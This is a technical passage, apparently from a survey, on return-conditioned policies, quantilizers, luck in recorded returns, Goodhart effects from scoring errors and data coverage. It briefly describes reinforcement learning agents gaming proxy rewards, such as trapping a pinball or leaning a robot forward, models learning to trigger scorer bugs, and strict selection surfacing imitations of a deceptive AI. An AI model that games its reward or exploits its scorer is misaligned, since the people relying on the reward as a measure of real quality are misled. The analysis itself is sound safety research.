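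Conditioning on the top 16% still satisfies Taylor's cost bound in this case. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is β(a) × P(top 16% | a) / 0.16, which is at most β(a)/0.16 because P(top 16% | a) cannot exceed 1. So in a one-step task, a percentile-conditioned policy has the same guarantee against hidden costs as a quantilizer, but it can have a lower average return.

The two methods agree when each action always leads to the same return, because ranking outcomes then also ranks actions. The most important case is scored text. If we treat a whole answer as one action and the scorer always gives the same answer the same score, exact conditioning on the top 5% of answers to a prompt is a quantilizer with the original model as its base distribution and the score as its utility function. When many answers have the same score, q is the share of answers with the requested label, which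 may not be the fraction the developer had in mind. If a label covers 3.5% of the data, conditioning on it can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 29.

### Why the bound can fail over many steps

In a task with many steps, conditioning changes the probability of every action along the way, and the changes multiply. As before, the conditioned policy multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, the ratio of the chances of success after and before the choice. "Success" here means finishing in the top fraction q. The environment behaves the same way whichever policy is acting, so the probability of a whole trajectory changes by the factor

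Q(s₁, a₁)/V(s₁) × Q(s₂, a₂)/V(s₂) × … × Q(s_n, a_n)/V(s_n).

In a deterministic environment, everything cancels except 1/V(s₁), as it does for text. From a fixed starting state, V(s₁) is q, so conditioning makes no trajectory more than 1/q times as likely, and Taylor's bound holds for whole episodes.

If the environment involves luck, the same product can be rearranged as

1/V(s₁) × Q(s₁, a₁)/V(s₂) × Q(s₂, a₂)/V(s₃) × … × Q(s_n, a_n).

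Each middle factor is the chance of success just before the environment responds, divided by the chance just after. When the agent is unlucky, the chance falls, so the factor is above 1 and can be arbitrarily large.

A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose 5% of episodes happen to reach a state where every action succeeds, and the other 95% reach a state where only one action does. That action causes serious hidden harm, and the behaviour policy takes it 0.1% of the time.

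In the data, the cost occurs in 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% of episodes. Since 5% + 0.095% = 5.095% of episodes succeed, the cost occurs in 0.095/5.095, or about 1.9%, of the successful ones. This is 19.6 times the rate in the data, which is the largest increase Taylor's bound allows for q = 5.095%. But when the conditioned policy runs, it still reaches the unlucky state 95% of the time. Every recorded success from that state followed the costly action, so the policy always takes it there. The cost therefore occurs in 95% of episodes, 1,000 times as often as in the data. Conditioning on success multiplies the rate by 19.6, and bad luck, which reduces the chance of success from 5.095% to 0.1%, multiplies it by another 51.

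A real quantilizer avoids this outcome. Carey points out that in a multi-step task, the "action" in Taylor's definition has to be a whole policy. Suppose the base distribution draws a fixed policy before each episode, and 0.1% of these policies would take the costly action in the unlucky state. Those policies always succeed, so they rank first. The others each succeed 5% of the time, and some of them fill the rest of the top 5.095%. A quantilizer sampling from that top 5.095% draws one of the costly policies with probability 0.1/5.095, just under 2%.

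| | Success | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes in the data | 5.1% | 0.095% |
| Successful episodes in the data | 100% | 1.9% |
| Quantilizer over whole policies | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Conditioned policy | 100% | 95% |

The conditioned policy succeeds far more often than the quantilizer, so it is the better choice if the cost is trivial. If the cost is severe, the quantilizer is much safer, but that is because it fails in 93% of episodes.

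Russo warns against confusing the states that appear in successful episodes with the states that the conditioned policy visits. The policy can copy the actions from successful episodes but "cannot re-create the luck". In the example, 1.9% of successful episodes pass through the unlucky state, compared with 95% of episodes under the conditioned policy. The guarantee that Russo proves for imperfectly trained models is also weaker when these frequencies differ, because the excess training loss is multiplied by the largest ratio of how often successful episodes visit a state to how often the conditioned policy does. This ratio is 1 in a deterministic environment and 19.6 in the example.

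Reading successful episodes may not reveal the problem. A developer who inspects 50 of them has a 39% chance of seeing no costly action. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies is large, averaging 18.6 over the successful episodes, but a small sample of these episodes may miss the unlucky state. It is better to run the conditioned policy in a simulator, or to compare the two policies on states from all the episodes, including failures.

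### Limiting the change at every step

One possible fix is to apply the percentile separately in each state. In the unlucky state, the policy would condition on the top 5% of that state's outcomes, with ties broken at random. The costly action would then have a probability of 0.1/5, or 2%, and the cost would occur in 1.9% of episodes, the same rate as with the quantilizer.

This works well here because there is only one real decision. With several decisions, the limits multiply. If every action can become 20 times as likely, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely. This is dangerous if the damage comes from a combination of actions, such as a series of small trades that together crash a market, but harmless if each action does separate damage, since the expected damage from each is still limited. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers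 behave poorly in repeated games.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) studies the more favourable case, in which the hidden cost is a penalty that adds up from step to step. A finite MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task with a limited number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the best policy under this cost assumption in polynomial time. The best policy can choose each action from the current state alone. This makes quantilization about as tractable as ordinary planning, but planning this way requires a model of the environment, which return conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

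A newer method sets the limit from data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy, a new policy optimised for reward, and the rate of violations that the user will tolerate. A violation might be a false medical claim or a protein that cells cannot produce. The method has three steps:

1. Take recorded actions from the safe policy, along with whether each was a violation, and weight each by how much more or less likely a candidate policy would be to take it. This estimates the candidate's violation rate without running it.
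2. Start with a strict limit on the ratio between the new and safe policies' probabilities, and loosen it for as long as the estimated rate, plus a safety margin, stays within the tolerance.
3. Use rejection sampling to draw actions from the new policy within that limit.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate then stays within the tolerance, even with limited data. In their experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits also improved the designs, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible molecules. The method can allow larger changes than a quantilizer with a cautious q, because it uses measured harm rather than a worst-case assumption. But it protects only against violations that someone has recorded, whereas Taylor's bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

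### Cloning the best demonstrations under a flawed reward

Carey tested quantilization by ranking human demonstrations by a flawed reward, keeping the top fraction, and training a network to imitate them. This is percentile cloning, so the experiments also show how conditioning on a percentile might behave when the score is wrong. There were three tasks, each with a proxy score and a separate measure of what the designer wanted:

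- In Mountain Car, the designer wanted the car to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. There were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score. The designer also wanted the player to avoid trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

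Standard reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers scored higher than these agents on the designer's measure in every task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Hopper, cloning the top 1% was substantially better than imitation, but cloning larger fractions made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but its results support this only for the comparison with reinforcement learning.

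Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies, because the hidden part of its reward can only be a penalty, but it was not the task where quantilization did best. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, as it was for percentile cloning in Breakout, since the top 10% of 380 games is only 38 games. Taylor's theorem describes exact sampling from the top fraction, which a network trained on so few games may approximate poorly.

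### Whether more power means less safety

Jermyn doubts that quantilization adds much to a generative model. Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted with the question of how a good person would accomplish some task. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a random well-meaning person. It is very unlikely to cause a disaster or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in human behaviour.

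To get more capable output, a user can ask for the work of an extremely capable person, or can draw 1/q samples and keep the best. Both methods move the output away from ordinary human behaviour, and the model's imitation of that behaviour is the reason for trusting it. A more capable biologist might invent something beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Very selective sampling may also produce text that no human would write, such as the work of a deceptive AI imitating a human expert. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful.

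Another objection is that keeping the best of 1,000 samples takes 1,000 times as much computation as drawing one, but provides only about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Jermyn expects that a developer would usually gain more by training a larger model for longer.

Keeping the best of n samples limits how much an output's probability can rise, as quantilization does. An output must appear among the n samples to be chosen, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most n. The method is not exactly quantilization, for the same reasons that it differs from conditioning on success.

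A prompt can also weaken the guarantee. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests viewing a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. For a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, the bound would allow the cost to be a billion times higher than for ordinary human text. The output is not necessarily harmful, but the bound offers practically no protection.

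One of several objections in the replies to Jermyn is that the comparison is with the wrong alternative. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximise reward directly, not safer than the generative models they are built from, and they are useful if the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The objection seems right, because a developer who needs better work than the base model usually produces has to select somehow, and the question is which method does the least harm. Carey's three tasks support the objection, since the quantilizers did better than direct reward maximisation in all of them.

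The same reply suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the extra computation. As with conditioning in general, this largely removes the objection about computation when a system gives many answers, but the second model only approximates the filtered distribution and may lose the guarantee.

In another reply, a commenter objects that the guarantee depends on a limit to how bad any one action can be. Taylor's theorem requires only that the average cost under the base distribution be finite, so single actions can be arbitrarily bad. But a finite average can still be intolerable, and if it comes mostly from very rare disasters, a developer cannot estimate it from ordinary data. Taylor also proposed a "targeted impact" version, in which the designer specifies a restricted domain where the system must have little effect, so that it could gain much of the benefit of maximising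 without a proportional cost. Jermyn could not see how this would lead to a different algorithm, and no one explains it in the replies.

Another suggestion is to raise the model's ability gradually by repeatedly training it on the top percentile of its own outputs. This is meant to keep the model acting like a human as it improves, rather than suddenly switching to imitating a deceptive AI. Jermyn considers this better than asking for superhuman work directly, but finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

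The bound supports only a weaker version of the claim that more power means less safety. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's outputs is seriously harmful. Selecting the top 5% can raise this rate to at most 0.2%, selecting the top 0.1% can raise it to at most 10%, and selecting the top 0.01% can raise it to 100%. The system reaches these limits only if all the harmful outputs score high enough to be selected. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in 10,000 however strict the selection is, and if harmful outputs tend to score badly, selection makes the system safer. A developer can find out which case applies by measuring how often known harms occur at each score level in the data. In tasks such as designing pathogens for vaccine research, where the same knowledge makes an answer both useful and dangerous, harmful outputs are likely to score near the top.

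## High scores that come from luck or from errors in scoring

An episode can get a high return because the agent chose well, because it was lucky, or because the scorer made a mistake. The label records only the total, so conditioning on a high label selects for all three. In the running example, 6% of the log has the top return of 10, and all of these episodes are Gamble:

P(Gamble | 10) = 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.06 = 1.

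A policy conditioned on a return of 10 therefore always gambles, and its return averages 2.0. The behaviour policy averages 5.0, so conditioning on the best return in the data does much worse than plain imitation.

The luck in an episode is its return minus the average return of its action. Gamble averages 2, so a win has luck of +8 and a loss has luck of −2. Over all Gamble episodes these cancel out, but conditioning on a return of 10 keeps only the wins. The policy can copy the decision to gamble, but its luck will average zero.

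### Why more data does not help

Luck can spoil even a modest request. Paster, McIlraith and Ba show this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a gambling task that has three actions, which the behaviour policy picks equally often. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, and it never returns 1. Among the episodes that returned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 does the same, so it averages

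2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

It loses money, although the user asked only for what the safe action guarantees.

More data cannot fix this, because −0.17 is already the result with unlimited data. The agent gambled in a third of the episodes that returned 1, and a larger dataset or network only reproduces that fraction more accurately. When Paster and colleagues increased the training data for a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million steps, the return-conditioned policy did not improve.

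The problem had been hard to see on the usual benchmarks because Atari games and simulated robots are nearly deterministic, so actions that worked once will usually work again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had found that return conditioning needs roughly this property to guarantee a good policy. Driving, conversation and games against unpredictable opponents lack that near-determinism.

### Goals that a policy can reach reliably

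A goal can be any recorded property of a trajectory, such as its return. Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the policy conditioned on it reaches it every time. They prove that this holds, given unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole episode, if

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal).

The environment must behave the same way in the episodes that reached the goal as it does in general. The gambling task breaks this condition, because the gamble wins every time in the episodes that returned 1 but only half the time overall.

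A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Training copies the action probabilities from the episodes that reached the goal. If the transition probabilities among those episodes also match the environment's, the policy produces each trajectory as often as it occurs among them, so it always reaches the goal.

The theorem also states the converse, that a goal is consistently achievable only if the condition holds, but this is too strong. In the earlier example of hidden costs, success in the data depends on luck, yet the conditioned policy always succeeds, because one costly action gets it out of the unlucky state. Independence from luck is therefore enough for reliability but not necessary.

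Independence also gives some protection against such harms. If the policy's trajectories have the same distribution as the episodes that reached the goal, no trajectory can be more than 1/P(goal) times as likely as it was in the data. This is Taylor's limit for quantilizers applied to whole episodes, and it holds even when the environment is random.

An earlier version of the theorem allowed policies that see only the current state. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample in which an episode has two steps, each with a choice of left or right, and the goal is to go the same way twice. At each step, half of the episodes that meet the goal go left, so a policy without memory chooses at random both times and misses the goal half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, but report that policies without memory work well in practice.

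### How ESPER removes luck from the labels

Paster and colleagues also propose a method, ESPER, which replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar behaviour. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts trajectories into clusters that reveal what the agent did but not how lucky it was.
2. A second network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on the original states and actions, with these averages as labels.

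The first phase is the difficult one. The clustering network minimises

−w₁ log P(action | state, cluster) + w₂ log P(next state | history, action, cluster),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen by the developer. The first term rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment does next. Another network makes that prediction, and the two train against each other. If the clusters separated winning gambles from losing ones, the predictor would use this to foresee the outcome, and the penalty would rise. Putting every trajectory in one cluster would avoid the penalty, but would reveal nothing about the agent's actions.

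With perfect clusters, the labels in the running example would be 6 for Steady, 2 for Gamble and 8 for Skilled. A user who requested the highest label would get Skilled, and no episode would be labeled 10 any more.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly but sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the data come from a nearly perfect player, and half from one that only stacks pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block them. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In 2048, the player gets 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The best possible average is 1 in every task. The scores below are for each method's best target, over three training runs.

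| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table lists a score of 0.80 for the decision transformer on Connect Four, but its text describes a maximum of 0.2, which means winning about 60% of games. The lower figure seems more likely, because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. If 0.80 is right, the decision transformer beat CQL on this task.

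CQL handles luck because value learning averages over outcomes. ESPER applies this averaging to the labels and leaves the policy's training unchanged. A deterministic environment involves no luck, so each trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL datasets for walking robots, ESPER scores 64.2 on average, against 62.7 for the decision transformer.

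The method depends on a good predictor of the environment, and training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings. Different runs can also produce different clusters.

### Dichotomy of Control

Because ESPER labels plans by their average return, a cautious plan and an aggressive one that both average 6 get the same label, and a policy conditioned on 6 may mix the two. Yang and colleagues avoid this with Dichotomy of Control, which conditions on a learned summary of the future, z, instead of a return. Their method also covers random rewards, whereas ESPER's penalty covers only random changes of state.

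The summary may describe the agent's later actions but must not reveal luck. Yang and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. At every step, they require

MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0.

In practice, a penalty pushes both quantities towards zero. If both reach zero and the networks fit the data exactly, the average return of the episodes with a given z equals the average return the policy gets when conditioned on that z, so a policy conditioned on a z with a high predicted return achieves that return on average.

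Nobody can write a good summary z by hand, so the program samples many from a learned distribution, estimates the average return of each with a value function, and conditions on the one with the highest estimate. This is a small search before the episode starts. It requires a learned value function, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid, but uses it only to rank summaries.

Yang and colleagues first tested Dichotomy of Control on two slot machines. The better one pays out with probability 1 − p, but the behaviour policy plays it with probability only p. The worse one pays out with probability p. With p = 0.1, 9% of all plays are wins on the better machine (0.1 × 0.9) and 9% are wins on the worse one (0.9 × 0.1). Conditioning on a win or cloning the winning episodes therefore chooses each machine half the time and wins 50% of games. That is more than the behaviour policy's 18%, but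 always playing the better machine would win 90%. Dichotomy of Control came close to the optimum for every p they tried.

Another test used FrozenLake, in which an agent crossing ice often slips sideways. With fairly good data, Dichotomy of Control did about as well as the decision transformer. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the decision transformer was hardly better than behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably. Dichotomy of Control also generally did better on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder ones such as a humanoid. Like return conditioning, it has trouble combining the good parts of different poor trajectories.

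### When a higher threshold stops helping

Conditioning on high return can still improve decisions when luck affects the outcome. Russo's guarantee of improvement applies when the probability of a success label is proportional to the return, as in the earlier calculation. Requiring the return to pass a threshold is a different objective, which may separate actions more sharply or favour the wrong ones.

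Russo derives the exact trade-off for a single decision. The gain from a threshold, divided by the gain from proportional labels, is

√(I_threshold / I_proportional) × correlation.

Each I is the action-influence under the corresponding definition of success, so the square root measures how much more sharply the threshold separates actions. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions.

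In the running example, proportional labels raise the average return from 5.0 to 5.84. A threshold of 6 raises it slightly more, to 5.95, because it excludes losing gambles. A threshold of 8 gives 5.75, and a threshold of 10 gives 2.0. At 10, the separation is 3.73 times as sharp, but the correlation is −0.96. Multiplying the gain of 0.84 by the product of these two numbers, −3.57, gives a loss of 3.0.

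Russo illustrates the same pattern with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine average 0.5 but tend to pay very little or nearly the maximum, each with a somewhat different spread. The other machine averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The behaviour policy plays them all equally often. With the 99 spreads distributed evenly over Russo's range, the results are:

| Condition | Best machine chosen | Average payout |
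|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Success proportional to payout | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The best machine pays more than 0.8 on 92% of plays, compared with about 30% for the others, so that threshold is good at identifying it. But it pays more than 0.99 on only 1.5% of plays, compared with about 7% for the others. The strictest threshold, 0.99, therefore favours volatile machines and makes the policy worse than the original.

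### Errors in the score

When a fixed test scores a text, this kind of luck can't affect the score, but the score can still be wrong. Some scoring errors are random, such as when a reviewer gives the same answer a 7 one day and an 8 the next. These behave like luck and average out. Other errors are systematic, such as when a scorer always overrates long answers. A model can learn to write text that triggers systematic errors, because the feature that causes them is in the text.

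Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the simplest case:

score = true value + error.

The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper examines how the average true value of the selected outputs changes as the score threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value, this change depends on how common very large errors are.

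Suppose first that a score's two parts, the true value and the error, each follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the true value then makes up half of any high score. The top 1% of outputs by score have an average true value of 1.9, and the top 0.01% have an average of 2.8. Stricter selection therefore keeps raising the average true value, though inefficiently. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average rises without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

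An error is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If its tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the gain from selecting high scores eventually disappears as selection becomes stricter, and the average true value is the same as with no selection. This happens because an extreme score is then more likely to come from one huge error than from a very good output. Keeping the new policy close to the original in KL divergence does not rule this out, because a policy can greatly raise its average score by very rarely producing outputs with enormous errors.

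A scoring bug can have the same effect at practical thresholds. Suppose the true values of 10,000 answers follow the normal distribution above, and a bug adds 10 points to ten randomly chosen answers but the scorer is otherwise exact. Of the 500 answers in the top 5%, 490 have high true values, and the average true value is 2.03, compared with 2.06 without the bug. The top 0.1% contains only the ten answers affected by the bug, and their true values average 0. Conditioning on a moderate percentile is therefore much safer than conditioning on the highest score in the data.

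Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. One such model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that the reward model scores too highly, but this raised the score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, and the chat model would almost never write the highest-scoring sequence. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

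### Errors that depend on the true value

Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal, as before, but only mediocre outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1, have errors in their scores. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Raising the score threshold from 1 to 3 then lowers the average true value from 0.74 to 0.34, because most outputs that pass are mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores. As the threshold keeps rising, the average slowly approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, but they are right that it does not grow without limit. They suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains why optimising a reward model too far reduced true quality in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

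Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependence more generally. If the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value at a high score threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The proof covers the case a > b, where a + c is always positive and selection helps. If the error varies more than the true value and the two are strongly negatively correlated, a + c can be negative. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25m, so stricter selection makes the outputs worse. This could happen if persuasive writing earned high scores and the most persuasive answers tended to be wrong.

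Results can be even worse when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which poor outputs tend to have the largest errors, and strict selection drives the true value to its minimum. Independent errors can make selection useless, but they cannot push the average true value below where it started. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same range of outcomes, from useless to harmful, for selecting a top fraction by score.

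### Averaging, advantages and rescoring

Averaging over outcomes, as ESPER and Dichotomy of Control do, removes luck but not systematic scoring errors, which are the same every time. Averaging needs enough examples of each kind of behaviour, because an average of a few outcomes still depends partly on luck. If a log contained 1,000 different actions like Gamble, each tried five times, about seven of them would average 8 or more.

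Conditioning on an estimated advantage also removes luck, but only if the developer estimates both the action's expected return and the baseline subtracted from it. Kumar and colleagues computed their advantage labels from the observed return, so the labels still include luck after the action. In the running example, a winning gamble would have an advantage of 10 − 5 = 5, still the highest in the log. Using each action's expected return instead gives advantages of 1 for Steady, −3 for Gamble and 3 for Skilled. This requires a learned value function, whose errors can put bad actions among the highest labels.

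Developers can reduce scoring errors by rescoring the examples with the top label using a more careful method, such as human review or a more thorough set of tests. In the earlier example, the scorer accepted the 4% of answers that were correct and another 1% that were wrong. If a second check catches nine in ten of the wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones, the share of wrong answers under the "good" label falls from 20% to 0.1/4.1, or 2.4%. Only 5% of the answers need the second check. The check fails if both scorers make the same mistakes, so a second model of the same type is a poor choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi similarly suggest combining several different scores so that their errors partly cancel.

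Rescoring can help with luck too, if the developer has a simulator. Repeating the same actions from each episode in the top slice would show that Gamble averages 2 and Skilled averages 8.

### Plotting requested against achieved returns

Developers can find many of these failures by running the policy at a range of targets and plotting the average return against the request. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return. If every policy earned what the user asked for, the points would lie on the diagonal. The running example gives:

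| Requested return | Share of the log | Average achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 2 |
| 6 | 60% | 6 |
| 8 | 10% | 8 |
| 10 | 6% | 2 |

When returns depend partly on luck, the achieved returns are closer to the middle than the requested ones. Requesting a return of 10 yields far less on average, while requesting 0 yields more than 0, because the losing gambles in the data were unlucky and can win when repeated. Each point on a plot of achieved against requested return should average many runs, since a single run with a target of 10 has a 20% chance of matching it exactly.

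How often a target return appears in the training data helps to identify why the achieved return falls short of it. Paster and colleagues drew a histogram of the training labels behind each of their plots. If the target is common, luck is a likely explanation, and more data of the same kind will not help. If it is rare or absent, the network may not have learned what to do there. Testing only the usual target makes it hard to distinguish these causes because, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set it above the theoretical maximum.

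With ESPER's labels, the points in Paster and colleagues' plots lie much closer to the diagonal, at least for targets within the range of the training labels. This helps developers who cannot try many targets in the real environment, because a label roughly predicts the return the policy will get.

The plot doesn't show systematic scoring errors. Suppose the model in the scoring-bug example learns what triggers the bug. When a user requests a score of 10, the outputs score about 10 and the point lies on the diagonal, even though the outputs' true value averages 0. The plot also doesn't show harms that the score leaves out. In the unlucky-state example, the policy achieves the requested 100% success but causes the hidden harm in 95% of episodes.

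To catch scoring errors, developers also need to plot an independent measure of quality against the requested score. If that measure levels off or falls while the achieved score keeps rising, the model is learning the scorer's mistakes, and the best score to request is near where that measure peaks.

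## Requesting a return higher than any in the data

Users often want a system to do better than the people or programs that produced its data, so they may request a return above the best one on record. The result depends mainly on coverage, the probability of the requested return in the training data. The running example can illustrate three cases:

- A return of 6 is common. It makes up 60% of the log, so the network has plenty of examples to learn from.
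- A return can be possible but rare. Suppose the behaviour policy has a fourth action, which it takes once in 1,000 decisions and which always returns 11. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on 11 would always take this action. But a log of 1,000 decisions contains only one example on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.
- A return of 12 never occurs, because no action produces it. Its coverage is zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer.

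The network accepts any number as input, so it still outputs an action when the user requests 12, but the data do not determine which action. A network that treats 12 like 10, the nearest return in the data, always gambles and averages 2. A network that ignores unfamiliar requests and follows the behaviour policy averages 5. A third network might extend the trend from 6 to 8, choose Skilled and average 8. All three could fit the log equally well, so a developer cannot tell from the training loss which one they have.

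A return of 7 is also missing from the log, but this matters less because 7 lies between two common returns. Whether the network picks Steady, Skilled or a mixture of the two, its average return will be between 6 and 8.

### How much coverage a guarantee needs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how close a return-conditioned policy comes to the return the user requests. They consider tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and make three assumptions:

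- From every starting state, the requested return has a probability of at least α in the data.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward, as it does for the decision transformer.

With unlimited data, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

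ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

The ratio ε/α appears because lucky episodes can make up a larger share of the episodes the policy imitates when the requested return is rare. If 1 episode in 1,000 is lucky and 1 in 10 earns the requested return, at most 1% of the imitated episodes are lucky. If only 1 in 1,000 earns that return, all the imitated episodes could be lucky.

In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if coverage is 10%. At 1% coverage, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If the environment is fully deterministic, the limit is zero for any coverage above zero, so the policy earns exactly the return the user requests. It is optimal if the user requests the best achievable return.

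With limited data, the network only approximates the conditional distribution. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this costs at most a further

(C/α) × H² × √(2L).

L is the network's average error, measured as a KL divergence over the states and returns in the data. C is the largest ratio of how often the exact conditioned policy visits a state to how often the behaviour policy does. Coverage must now be at least α in every state, not only at the start. The factor 1/α appears because the training loss averages over all recorded returns. If the requested return makes up 1% of them, the network's error on that return can be 100 times its average error. The limit shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues are unsure whether this slow rate is real or a weakness of their proof.

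### Coverage can shrink exponentially with the horizon

A deterministic environment does not remove the need for data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the first action leads to one of two places, and the behaviour policy goes to each equally often. In the better place, the agent earns 1 per step while it repeats an action that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time. In the worse place, it earns 0.5 per step while it repeats an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time.

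To earn a return of k, the agent needs k rewarding actions in the better place or 2k in the worse one. The probability of doing so is proportional to 0.1^k in the better place and to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k, in the worse one. Up to a return of H/2, each extra unit of requested return therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the better place by 0.4, which makes the policy more likely to choose the worse one.

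Only returns above H/2 are impossible in the worse place, so only requesting one of these leads the policy to the better place. Such returns have a probability of at most about 0.5 × 10^(−H/2). With ten steps, a developer would need about 200,000 episodes to expect one example, and with 20 steps about 20 billion. Percentile cloning has the same problem, because the useful fraction of the data is just as small.

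Value learning can solve this task with about 100 episodes, as long as it treats each action as having the same effect at every step. About 50 episodes would reach the better place, and about five of those would include the rewarding action, which is enough to learn that the action earns 1 and can be repeated. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that when value learning penalises poorly covered actions, it needs data only on the steps the best policy would take. Those steps can come from different episodes.

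Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in trained networks. Their data came from a point taking a random walk on a plane, with a drift towards one corner. The point earned 1 per step in a central goal area and −1 per step in a ring around it. The ring was larger than the goal, so even walks that reached the goal usually lost more than they gained. Return-conditioned networks trained on these walks did not learn to earn a positive return. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, the networks did well, though not as well as IQL.

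### Joining parts of different trajectories

Sometimes the data contain every part of a good solution, but in different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with a small example that return conditioning cannot generally combine these parts, even with unlimited data.

Suppose some episodes start at A. Half of them go to a junction, where they always turn the wrong way, and the other half take a route that earns nothing, so all episodes from A return 0. Other episodes start at B, go to the same junction, turn the right way and return 1. An agent starting at A should go to the junction and turn the right way, but no recorded episode from A does this.

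If the user requests 1 from A, coverage is zero. If the user requests 0, the policy reaches the junction half the time, but its target there is still 0, so it turns the wrong way. A program that raised the target to 1 at the junction would succeed in half its attempts. This could still fail with a decision transformer, which also takes the history as input, because no episode in the data that began at A earned 1.

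Value learning solves the problem by working backwards. It learns the junction's value, 1, from the episodes that start at B, then assigns that value to the action at A that leads to the junction. This works because the junction's value does not depend on how the agent arrived.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether networks could overcome this by generalising. In one navigation dataset, some trajectories went upwards from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. A simple network that saw only the current state did almost as well as value learning, while the decision transformer failed completely. When the researchers added trajectories that went right from the start, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common first move, which happened to be correct.

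Joining recorded segments is easier when the program sets a new target return in every state. Chen and colleagues trained a decision transformer on random walks through a graph. At each node it predicted a return, biased toward high values, and 15.8% of the paths it produced were new combinations of recorded segments.

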